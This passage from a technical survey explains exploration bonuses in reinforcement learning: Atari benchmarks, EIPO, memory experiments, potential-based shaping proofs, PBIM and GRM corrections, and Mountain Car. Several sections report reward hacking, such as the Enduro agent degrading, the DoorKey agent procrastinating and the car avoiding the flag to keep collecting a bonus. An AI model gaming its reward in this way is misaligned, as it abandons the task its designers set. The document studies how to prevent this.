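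These games were considered hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy could not score well in them. Taïga and colleagues point out that stronger agents now can, except in Pitfall!, where every method still failed.

The researchers then tested all 60 Atari games in the standard collection. By final score, RND did better than epsilon-greedy in 25 games, worse in 34 and the same in one. CTS did better in 18, worse in 41 and the same in one. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but some are very large. CTS raised the score in Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028, but lowered it in Elevator Action from 75,946 to zero. RND lowered the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675.

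A low final score may only mean that the agent never learned to play, but in the racing game Enduro, the agent with ICM learned to play well and then got worse. It averaged 1,727 points after 10 million frames, 1,683 after 50 million, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. Without the bonus, the same agent stayed above 2,100 from 50 million frames onwards. The decline looks like reward hacking, because the agent had already found the task reward and the only difference was the bonus. Unstable training could also cause such a decline, and the scores alone aren't enough to rule that out.

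Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have made the bonuses too strong for easier games. To check, Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five other games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. The best coefficient for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while RND's stayed at 0.00005. Scores rose in the games used for tuning, but neither method improved on easy games outside that group.

Extending training to a billion frames did not help much either. Scores in most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and in Montezuma's Revenge, only RND improved. The researchers suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress.

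They also offer a reason why Rainbow benefits so little. Rainbow stores past experience and replays some of it more often than the rest, so it can learn many times from an important event it saw only once, without a bonus to make it go back. Other improvements in learning may also reduce the need for a bonus. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and has no exploration bonus, roughly matched Rainbow with ICM in Montezuma's Revenge.

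The comparison tests the bonuses themselves more than the complete methods. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges that it left out other parts of RND's design that were critical to RND's results. Bonuses did better in a separate test on 57 games. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) found that pseudo-counts and RND often beat its own simpler method on hard exploration games, but significantly lowered performance on the others.

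### Why one coefficient does not suit every game

The first difficulty is that the size of the bonus relative to the task reward varies from game to game. Eric Chen, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, looked for the coefficient that would make RND's bonus about as large as the task reward in each of six games. It was 5 in Venture and Time Pilot, about 6 in Star Gunner, 23 in James Bond, 30 in Yars' Revenge and 388 in Enduro. At a coefficient of 5, the bonus would match the task reward in Venture but be only about 1 per cent of it in Enduro. At 388, it would be nearly 80 times the task reward in Venture.

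A well-chosen coefficient may not stay right, because bonuses fade at different rates, and a prediction-error bonus may hardly fade at all in a game that keeps producing new images. A bonus that stays high everywhere doesn't help the agent choose where to go. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that a bonus lowered the score in Q\*bert because the predictive model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus.

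Some games also need no bonus. If ordinary play produces frequent rewards, the agent can already learn from them, and the bonus mostly competes with them. In James Bond, PPO averaged 13,416 points without a bonus and 3,972 with RND.

Chen and colleagues tried several coefficients in each game, from values that made the bonus negligible to values that made it dominate, and none worked well in all the games. In James Bond, a bonus larger than the task reward worked better than a very small one. Making the two about equal helped in James Bond and hurt in Yars' Revenge. The search didn't support a general rule that easy games need a smaller coefficient.

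### Adjusting the bonus during training

Chen and colleagues proposed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a method that sets the weight automatically. It starts from the constraint that a policy must earn the highest possible task return, and looks for the policy with the highest composite return among those that do. The bonus could then affect which of these top-scoring policies is chosen, but could never lead to a lower score.

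A standard way to handle such a constraint is to subtract a penalty for breaking it. Here the penalty is a multiplier, α, times the amount by which the policy's task return falls short of the best possible. The agent then maximises the return from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

Dividing by 1 + α does not change which policy is best, so this is the usual composite reward with beta equal to 1/(1 + α). EIPO starts with α at 0.5, which gives a beta of about 0.67. Raising α to 9 would reduce beta to 0.1.

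The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. The two policies take turns:

1. The mixed policy, which pursues both rewards, plays the game. The task policy learns from these games, so it can make use of any reward that the mixed policy has found.
2. When this stage stops making progress, the task policy plays and the mixed policy learns from its games.
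3. When the second stage stops making progress, the algorithm estimates the difference between the two policies' task returns. If the mixed policy earns less than the task policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls.
4. The cycle starts again with the new α.

A policy can learn from another policy's games only if the two behave similarly. EIPO therefore uses PPO's limit on how much an update can gain by making the two policies differ.

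Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small grid world. The agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a goal at the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contained dots that moved to random places in each episode, so they kept producing an RND bonus. The dots distracted the RND agent, which did worse than an agent without a bonus, while the EIPO agent did best. During the first half-million steps α fell, giving the bonus more weight. α levelled off once the agent had found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

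The researchers trained agents on 61 Atari games, for about 49 million frames in most of them. They measured the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one method scores higher than a run of another in the same game, averaged over games. For RND against PPO without a bonus, it was 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding RND was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. For EIPO with RND's bonus, it was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67).

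Part of the improvement could come from rescaling, because EIPO also divides the task reward by a running measure of its spread, as RND does with the bonus. The table shows average scores with and without this rescaling.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND with rescaled task reward | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
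| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

Rescaling alone undid the harm in James Bond, which suggests that RND had failed there mainly because the two rewards were on different scales. Rescaling hardly helped in Star Gunner, where EIPO more than doubled the score of the agent without a bonus. Across all the games, rescaling gave RND only a slight advantage over PPO without a bonus. EIPO also beat a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule, with a probability of improvement of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, which is consistent with such a schedule, but in Carnival it fell near the end, just as the score jumped.

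EIPO sometimes suppresses a useful bonus. In Gopher, RND more than doubled the score, but EIPO did slightly worse than PPO alone. Chen and colleagues also compared EIPO and RND on the 30 games in which RND beat PPO, expressing scores as multiples of PPO's. The mean was 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND. Nearly all of EIPO's mean comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO averaged 0.2 points, so even a modest score is a very large multiple. The median was 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND.

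The constraint would protect the task return if the algorithm could enforce it exactly, but EIPO does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It uses the task policy in place of the best possible one. If neither the task policy nor the policy trained with the bonus has found a distant reward, both earn nothing and the constraint appears to hold. Beta also never reaches zero, however large α becomes.

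In Kaboom!, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM gives a high bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the damage. In Enduro, where ICM had also ruined Rainbow's score, EIPO still did poorly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its being unable to turn the bonus off completely. Some methods that rewrite the bonus itself do have proofs that they leave the best policy unchanged.

### Exploration and memory

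An agent can also explore well and fail to use what it finds. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) studied agents that saw only part of their situation and had to remember the rest. The researchers compared five neural networks with memory and one without, in three environments, with ten runs of each combination. They trained all of them with PPO and a coefficient of 0.03.

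They used two episodic bonuses, which restart in every episode. E3B rewards the agent for reaching observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. In a grid, it works much like a bonus based on how often the agent has visited each square. NovelD rewards the agent for moving from a familiar observation to a less familiar one, as measured by RND, but only the first time it sees the new observation in that episode.

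The environments required different kinds of memory:

- In MysteryPath, an invisible path leads to a goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends. The agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember it.
- In MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. Guessing succeeds half the time.
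- In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols one after another and has to repeat them in reverse order.

The table gives success rates without a bonus and with E3B, when the agent received a task reward only for success.

| Network | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 50% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 50% → 98% | 91% → 93% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 49% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
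| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 76% → 97% | 33% → 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 86% → 76% | 1% → 1% |
| No memory | 6% → 0% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

With E3B, three networks that had been guessing learned MemoryS13. Once the bonus had led them to look at the object, they had to remember only one fact. NovelD produced similar gains. Mamba-2 had already learned the task in most runs, and its apparent drop in score could be due to chance.

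In TinyReproduce, the bonus could not help because the symbols appear on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does, so there is nothing to explore. A wrong answer ends the episode, so any remaining bonus encourages correct answers, as the task reward does.

The networks differed most on MysteryPath. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet succeeded more often with the extra exploration, while GRU and LSTM gained little. E3B reduced the success rate of the agent without memory from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that exploring more does not help an agent that cannot remember what it found. The form of the bonus may add to the problem, since E3B depends on where the agent has already been in the episode, which an agent without memory cannot know.

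The coefficient mattered here too. Raising E3B's coefficient from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced success in MysteryPath to zero for two networks that had benefited from the bonus, though the researchers ran each only once.

### When a bonus helps, does nothing or harms

Malegaonkar and colleagues next changed only the task reward in MysteryPath. In one version, the agent received 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. RetNet succeeded 75 per cent of the time without a bonus, and adding E3B lowered this to 61 per cent. GRU, LSTM and Mamba-2 also did worse with E3B. NovelD, which gives its bonus less often, interfered less and even raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 67 to 82 per cent.

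A second version gave small, frequent rewards for going back to squares the agent already knew. The rewards were too small to make going back the best policy, but without a bonus every network with memory succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Adding the E3B bonus brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back up to 55 and 62 per cent. Frequent rewards therefore make a bonus unnecessary only if they guide the agent towards what the task requires.

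A third version subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. The best policy was the same as before, since an agent that has learned the path avoids the penalty. But without a bonus, all six networks ended with a success rate of zero. The agents learned to stay on squares they had already found to be safe until time ran out, and so never found the goal. Adding either bonus brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to success rates between 55 and 59 per cent. NovelD did this even though its average bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty. A bonus smaller than the penalty was therefore enough, provided it got the agent to the goal often enough for the task reward to drive learning from then on.

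Together with the Atari results, these experiments suggest that a bonus helps when the agent rarely reaches the task reward without one, seeking novelty leads towards that reward, and the agent can learn from what it finds. The bonus does little when the agent already reaches the reward, as in Freeway, or when the agent's actions cannot reveal anything useful. It is likely to hurt when it competes with a task reward that already guides the agent well, or when its coefficient is too high.

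Whether the bonus raises or lowers the score depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game. In Chopper Command, adding RND lowered Rainbow's score by almost four-fifths but raised PPO's average from 8,225 to 9,466.

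## Grid worlds and a cliff: bonuses rewritten to leave the best policy unchanged

Some methods rewrite the bonus so that no policy can gain from it over a whole episode. They grew out of work on an older problem with rewards for progress, best known from the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle.

### Rewarding progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. When the agent received an extra reward for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles. A rider on a circle approaches the goal for half of each lap. If the agent is rewarded for that half and not penalized for the other, it gains reward on every lap, and reaching the goal would only stop it from collecting more.

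The designers chose the reward for progress with the goal in mind, so it was not an exploration bonus. But like the screen in the earlier example, it let the agent collect reward forever without doing the task. According to Bahrpeyma, the bicycle case prompted the theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved a year later in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

The theorem concerns potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from a state s to a state s′:

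F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F then leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chose. If the potential is higher near the goal, the agent still earns a reward for approaching but loses that reward when it rides away.

### Why circling now earns nothing

Suppose a rider can go from A to B and from B to C, with each state nearer to the goal than the last. From C, the rider can either enter the goal, which gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode, or return to A. With gamma at 0.99 and a plain reward of 1 for each move from A to B or from B to C, one lap is worth 1.99 and circling forever is worth about 67, while going straight to the goal is worth about 11.8.

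We now replace the plain reward with potentials of 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for the goal. The last column gives each reward's value at the start of the ride from A.

| Move | Added reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0.9900 |
| B to C | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0.9702 |
| C back to A | 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.9602 |
| C to the goal | 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.9602 |

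The added rewards total zero over a lap and over the direct route, so the two now differ only in the task reward, which is worth 9.80 to a rider who goes to the goal and nothing to one who circles. For a rider who starts at B, the added rewards total −1 by either route, so they don't affect the choice.

The general proof works the same way. Over an episode that passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on up to sN, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

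[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s1), and the second subtracts it again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s2), and the third subtracts that. Everything cancels except the two ends:

γ^N × Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, and is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. That leaves −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

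An added reward with a fixed total can still speed up learning, because the agent receives 0.99 for moving from A to B before it has learned about the later loss of 2. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at the potentials. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at the values. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function as the potential when the designer knows it. The best actions in each state then have an average shaped reward of zero and all others have a negative average, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead.

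### What "necessary" means, and how episodes must end

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, only an added reward with the potential form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Any other added reward may make a poor policy optimal, though it need not do so in every task. The bonus from the screen in the earlier example does not have the potential form, but it is harmless when beta is low enough for the distance to the goal, so a designer who knows that distance can use it safely.

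Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for why, without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. If a loop had a positive sum, an agent could repeat it for unlimited reward, and in a task with small enough rewards it would do best to keep going around. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with conservative fields in physics, such as gravity, where a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no energy by any route. The paper uses the comparison to strengthen the 1999 result on necessity.

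The term γ^N × Φ(sN) can remain when an episode ends, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent stands next to two exits. One gives a task reward of 1 and has a potential of 2, and the other gives no task reward but has a potential of 4. Ignoring the potential of the agent's current state, which affects both equally, the first exit is worth 1 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.98, and the second is worth 0.99 × 4, or 3.96. The agent would choose the exit with no task reward. In 2017, Marek Grzes proposed the standard remedy of counting the potential as zero at the last step, wherever the episode ends. The exits are then worth 1 and 0, the same as their task rewards.

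### Why exploration bonuses do not fit the theorem

In the original theorem, the potential is a fixed function of the state, but an exploration bonus also depends on what the agent has done before. Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change with time. To use this extension, a designer who starts with an exploration bonus must still find a potential that would produce it.

A 2015 method converted rewards into potentials automatically. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Behboudian and colleagues later found that it keeps the first action of an episode optimal for the original task, but that later actions may not be. Their alternative lowers the bonus's coefficient to zero during training, which preserves the best policy by removing the bonus. Lidayan and colleagues defined potentials over the agent's knowledge as well as its position.

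### Giving the bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues noticed that any sequence of bonuses already has almost the right form. Let F_t be the bonus at step t, and let U_t be the discounted total of all the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. By the definition of a return, U_t equals F_t plus γ times U_(t+1), and therefore

F_t = U_t − γ × U_(t+1)

Setting the potential at step t to −U_t turns this into γΦ_(t+1) − Φ_t. The algorithm doesn't have to compute U_t, which depends on the future, because it needs only the bonus F_t and already has it.

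The difficulty is again at the two ends. The total is now U_0, the sum of all the bonuses, and the agent can raise it by its choice of actions. Forbes and colleagues therefore changed the potential of the final step so that the total comes to zero. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), works as follows in an episode of N steps numbered from 0 to N − 1:

1. At every step before the last, the agent receives its bonus as usual.
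2. At the last step, it receives no new bonus. The algorithm subtracts every earlier bonus, first dividing each one by gamma once for every step since the agent received it.

With gamma at 0.99, a bonus of 1 received a hundred steps before the end of an episode leads to a final deduction of 1/0.99^100, or 2.73. Discounted back to the moment of the bonus, that deduction is worth 0.366 × 2.73, which is exactly 1. The deduction grows at the same rate that discounting shrinks it, so the agent gains nothing by delaying it. If the algorithm subtracted the plain total instead, the agent would keep a net gain of 1 − 0.366, or 0.63, and would do best to make episodes long.

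At any point in an episode, the agent's choices then cannot change the total discounted value of the added rewards. Any bonus it collects from now on will cancel out by the end, and the deduction for earlier bonuses, discounted to the current step, is the same whenever the episode ends. In the example of the goal and the screen, suppose a time limit ends every episode after 500 steps. An agent that watches the screen until the limit has a composite return of zero at any beta, and one that walks to the goal still has 0.90.

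The proof requires episodes to end, because an agent that could watch the screen forever would never face the deduction. It also requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it, since otherwise the agent could change the amount still to be deducted. Visit counts, prediction errors and RND meet this second condition, but empowerment generally does not, because it depends partly on what the agent could do next.

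### The bias against finishing

If every bonus is later deducted, an agent whose value estimates included the deduction from the start would ignore the bonus. Forbes and colleagues rely on the agent learning about the deduction slowly. The critic learns about early bonuses at once, but it learns about the deduction only after value estimates have spread back from the end of the episode. In the meantime, the bonus can lead the agent to places it would not otherwise have reached.

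Delaying the deduction can also slow learning. Exploration bonuses are normally positive, so the agent receives small gains throughout an episode and then a large loss at the end. Suppose it earns a bonus of 0.1 at each of the first 49 steps and reaches the goal at the fiftieth, for a task reward of 1. With gamma at 0.99 the deduction is about 6.4, so the agent receives −5.4 the first time it reaches the goal. Early in training it may learn that states near the end of an episode are bad and states near the beginning are good, which is the reverse of the truth in a task that ends at the goal. The theorem implies that a perfect learner would eventually correct this, but an agent that has learned to avoid the goal may take a long time to do so.

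Forbes and colleagues therefore introduced a normalised version. It subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new bonus, then takes back the adjusted bonuses at the last step. In the example, if the running average is 0.1, the adjusted bonuses are all zero and the agent receives the full reward of 1 at the goal. In general, above-average bonuses become positive and below-average ones negative, so the expected deduction is about zero and a long episode is no longer good or bad in itself. The proof still holds because the agent's current action does not affect the running average.

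### Taking each bonus back sooner

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a longer paper from the same group, extends the method to generalised reward matching (GRM), in which a matching function sets how much of each bonus the algorithm subtracts at each later step. The shares of each bonus must add up to 1, and the algorithm cannot subtract any share before the agent has received that bonus. The paper proves that every reward of this kind preserves the optimal policies, and that GRM can reproduce any optimality-preserving reward that has the potential form. It gives no general rule for choosing a good matching function.

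The experiments used a single number, the delay D. GRM subtracts each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or at the last step if that is sooner. When D is 0, GRM subtracts each bonus immediately, so the agent learns from the task reward alone. When D is as long as the episode, GRM is the same as PBIM.

When D is 1, the agent receives a bonus of 1 now and a deduction of 1/0.99, or 1.0101, at the next step. Discounted by one step, the deduction is worth 0.99 × 1.0101, or 1, so the discounted sum is zero. The next table applies both methods, without normalisation, to a four-step episode with invented bonuses.

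| Step | Original bonus | PBIM | GRM with a delay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.51 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | −1.79 | −0.25 |
| Discounted total | 1.93 | 0 | 0 |

A short delay keeps the deductions small and close to their causes, but it changes the reward at each step. With D at 1, the reward is roughly the change in the bonus. An agent that moves from a place with a bonus of 0.1 to one with a bonus of 0.5 gains about 0.4. If it stays among places that all give 0.5, it loses about 0.005 a step. The method therefore rewards entering an unfamiliar region and slightly discourages remaining there. With a long delay, the deductions come long after their causes and can become large, because the rescaling factor grows with every step. Over 640 steps at a gamma of 0.99, the factor exceeds 600, and games such as Montezuma's Revenge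 can last much longer.

### A key and a door

The first test was DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. In an 8-by-8 grid, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives nothing. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 area in front of it. An episode stops after 640 steps.

The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of steps the agent has spent on its current square during the episode, counted separately with and without the key. The coefficient α has the same role as beta. The count restarts with each episode, so any change the bonus makes to the best policy is permanent. Forbes and colleagues call the likely result procrastination. An agent about to reach the goal loses 1 − γ by waiting one more step, but it gains a bonus of α/(n + 1) if it has already spent n steps on its square.

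Three settings were chosen to vary how attractive waiting is. With α at 0.005 and gamma at 0.99, an agent that waits next to the goal loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025, so waiting always leaves it worse off. With gamma at 0.995, the loss is only 0.005. An agent that has just arrived on a new square then gains by waiting for two steps when α is 0.02, and for three when α is 0.025.

All agents learned with PPO and a network with memory, for 10 million steps across 16 parallel copies of the grid. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average episode length at the end of training (shorter is better). The number in brackets is how many million steps the agent took to reach that length.

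| Reward | α 0.005, gamma 0.99 | α 0.02, gamma 0.995 | α 0.025, gamma 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 35.9 (2.95) | 634.8 (never) | 634.8 (never) |
| Unmodified bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 (2.29) | 635.9 (never) | 634.7 (never) |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 (1.85) | 37.1 (1.50) | 38.0 (1.19) |
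| GRM, delay 10, not normalised | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.17) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 (8.71) | 36.3 (2.62) | 37.5 (1.67) |
| GRM, delay 1, not normalised | 36.2 (5.39) | 634.5 (never) | 35.7 (5.86) |

At the higher gamma, the agent needed a bonus to learn the task, but with the unmodified bonus it took about 60 steps to reach the goal, while some agents with a corrected bonus took 36 to 38. This is good evidence of reward hacking as defined here, because the agent reached the goal reliably, the extra steps earned composite reward, and most of them disappeared when the researchers changed only the form of the bonus.

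The size of the improvement depended heavily on the version. GRM with a delay of 10 reached the goal in 37 or 38 steps in every setting, and without normalisation it was also the fastest learner in all three. Normalised PBIM learned quickly but levelled off at about 51 steps to the goal, even though its best policy is provably the same as the task's. The theorem does not guarantee that 10 million steps of PPO will find that policy. Without normalisation, PBIM failed completely at the higher gamma, as expected from its bias against finishing.

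The bonus hardly distorted the task in the first setting, so there was little to correct. Normalised PBIM took slightly longer to learn than the unmodified bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy task the agent may discover the deduction and therefore stop following the bonus before it has solved the task. Normalised GRM with a delay of 1 took 8.71 million steps, almost three times as long as the agent without a bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* attributes this to subtracting the average, which gives the agent a small reward for staying in places more familiar than usual.

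The first setting differs from the others in both γ and α, so the results don't separate their effects. The papers also don't report repeating the DoorKey training with different random seeds. Their significance tests compare episodes from the trained agents, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The gap between 60 steps and 37 appears in two settings and for several versions of GRM, so it is probably real, but the ranking of the faster methods is less certain.

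### Along the cliff

Cliff Walking is a textbook task in which the agent has to get from one end of a long grid's bottom row to the other. The squares in between are a cliff. The agent loses 100 points if it falls off, which ends the episode, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for every other move. The shortest route follows the edge and takes 13 moves, for a total of 88 points.

This task needs no exploration bonus, so Forbes and colleagues used it to test whether the corrections could keep an unhelpful bonus from doing harm. The agents used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores an estimated value for each action on each square, and their bonus came from RND. In such a small grid, RND's predictor would soon learn every square and the bonus would vanish. The researchers prevented this by making the predictor learn very slowly and multiplying its error by 1,000.

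In the original experiment, with 4,000 episodes and ten runs per method, the RND agent and the agent using PBIM without normalisation both failed to reach the goal. The agent using normalised PBIM earned the same average score as the agent without a bonus and followed the same short path beside the cliff.

The longer paper repeated the test with 5,000 episodes and a faster reduction in random actions. This time the RND agent reached the goal, but it took about 4,000 episodes to score about as well as the others, and it settled on a longer route. The agent without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, as did the agents with the normalised corrections. In a final test without random actions, the agent without a bonus and the two with GRM at a delay of 1 took the 13-move route in all ten runs.

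Nothing in this grid is random, and the RND bonus lasted only because the researchers had slowed the predictor, so *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* is misleading when it calls the agent's behaviour a textbook case of the noisy-TV problem. The experiment shows that a correction can neutralise a persistent bonus, but not how often an ordinary RND bonus would persist long enough to need correcting.

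The researchers also stretched the grid to 50 columns, where random moves rarely get past the cliff and a bonus might be useful. The two papers report different results. In the first, no agent learned a stable route in 10,000 episodes, but normalised PBIM found the goal and scored significantly better than the agent without a bonus, while RND never got beyond the 42nd column. In the second, with the same published settings, every method learned a route within about a step of the best, including Q-learning without a bonus. The second paper does not explain the difference. The evidence that these corrections speed up learning when rewards are sparse therefore comes mainly from DoorKey.

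## Mountain Car: a bonus that taught the car to avoid the goal

The corrections tested on DoorKey and Cliff Walking cancel every bonus before the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learns in one episode is useful in the next. They propose potentials that depend on the agent's knowledge, and tested one in Mountain Car. There, a plain bonus for climbing had taught the car to stay away from its goal.

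### A car too weak for the hill

Mountain Car comes from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis. A car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley, and at each step the agent accelerates left, accelerates right or coasts. In the standard version, described in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor near −0.5 and a flag on the right-hand hill at 0.5. Where the slope is steepest, gravity pulls the car back two and a half times as hard as the engine can push. A car that starts from rest on the valley floor and only accelerates right covers less than a third of the distance to the flag before it rolls back. To reach the flag, it must first climb the left slope to build up momentum.

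The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step, and the episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. Every policy that misses the flag scores −200, so the rewards don't help the agent choose between policies until the car first reaches the flag.

### Three rewards for climbing

Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with ten random seeds for each kind of reward. All three added rewards used displacement, the car's distance from the valley floor in either direction:

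- The displacement bonus gave the agent 4 times its current displacement at every step.
- The ordinary potential was 10 times the current displacement, and the agent received gamma times the new potential minus the old one.
- The record potential was 10 times the largest displacement so far in training, smoothed as described below. The agent again received gamma times the new potential minus the old one.

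The designers chose displacement because they knew that the car had to climb, much as the bicycle's designers rewarded progress towards the goal. Displacement doesn't measure novelty. The record potential is closer to an exploration bonus, because it rises only when the car goes further than before.

Suppose the car's record is 0.40, and it moves from 0.40 to 0.45 and then rolls back to 0.40. With gamma at 0.99, the added rewards are as follows.

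| Added reward | Moving out to 0.45 | Rolling back to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement bonus | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary potential | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| Record potential | 0.21 | −0.04 |

The displacement bonus helped the agents climb further early in training, but they eventually learned to avoid the flag so they could keep collecting the bonus. At any displacement above 0.25, the bonus is larger than the 1-point penalty for each step. The engine is too weak to hold the car high on a slope, but the car can still collect the bonus by swinging back and forth. If its displacement averages 0.45, it gains a net 0.8 points per step until it reaches the flag. If it never does, its task return is −200, the worst possible.

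This is reward hacking as defined here, since the agents settled on the behaviour and it earned more composite reward. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the behaviour depended on the multiplier of 4. With a multiplier of 1, the bonus would be smaller than the step penalty everywhere short of the flag, so a car next to the flag would only lose reward by staying in the valley.

The ordinary potential kept the best policy, as the theorem on potentials guarantees, but did not help the agents learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the agent loses too much when the car rolls back. Any successful run includes a descent from the left slope, which takes away what the agent earned by climbing it. Early in training, the agent receives a gain followed almost at once by a slightly larger loss.

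With the record potential, the agents explored further sooner, learned to reach the flag faster and did not start avoiding it. Rolling back carries almost no penalty because the record stays where it is. When the car goes beyond its record, smoothing sets the new record halfway between the old one and the car's displacement. A car with a record of 0.40 that reaches 0.45 has a new record of 0.425, so it can earn more by reaching 0.45 again. Without smoothing, one lucky swing would use up the bonus before the agent had learned to repeat it.

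The experiment compares three uses of the same measurement, so the cause of the failure is fairly clear. It provides less evidence about how the record potential compares with other exploration methods, because the researchers did not test a count bonus, RND or PBIM in this task.

### Knowledge as part of the state

The 1999 theorem requires a function of the task's state, and the record isn't one, because two cars can have the same position and speed but different records. Lidayan and colleagues solve this by enlarging the state to a pair, (s, h), where s is the physical state and h is the history of everything the agent has observed. The agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and updates these probabilities as h grows. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), an idea from the late 1950s.

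A policy for this larger problem specifies what to do after every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The best policy has the highest expected return over the agent's whole lifetime, including the reward lost while learning.

The paper illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where every meal is worth 21. There is a 10 per cent chance that a nearby bush has meals worth 150 each, and otherwise it has none. Each move between the plants subtracts 5, and the discount factor, gamma, is 0.95. Staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05, or 420, while moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth only 280. An algorithm that compares only fixed plans will therefore never try the bush. But a caterpillar that can act on what it finds, by returning to the weed if the bush is empty, can expect 600. According to Lidayan and colleagues, many common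 algorithms choose roughly as if they were comparing fixed plans, and exploration bonuses make up for the value they miss by doing so.

They split the value of a state into two parts. Let h0 be the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything, and let V be the expected return of the best learning algorithm. Then

value of opportunity = V(s, h0)

value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h0)

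The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. The value of information is how much the agent's experience changes that worth. For the new caterpillar on its weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If the caterpillar has visited the bush, found food and come back, the weed is worth 2,845, because the caterpillar can return to the bush for good. The value of information is then 2,245. If the bush was empty, the weed is worth only 420, and the value of information is −180.

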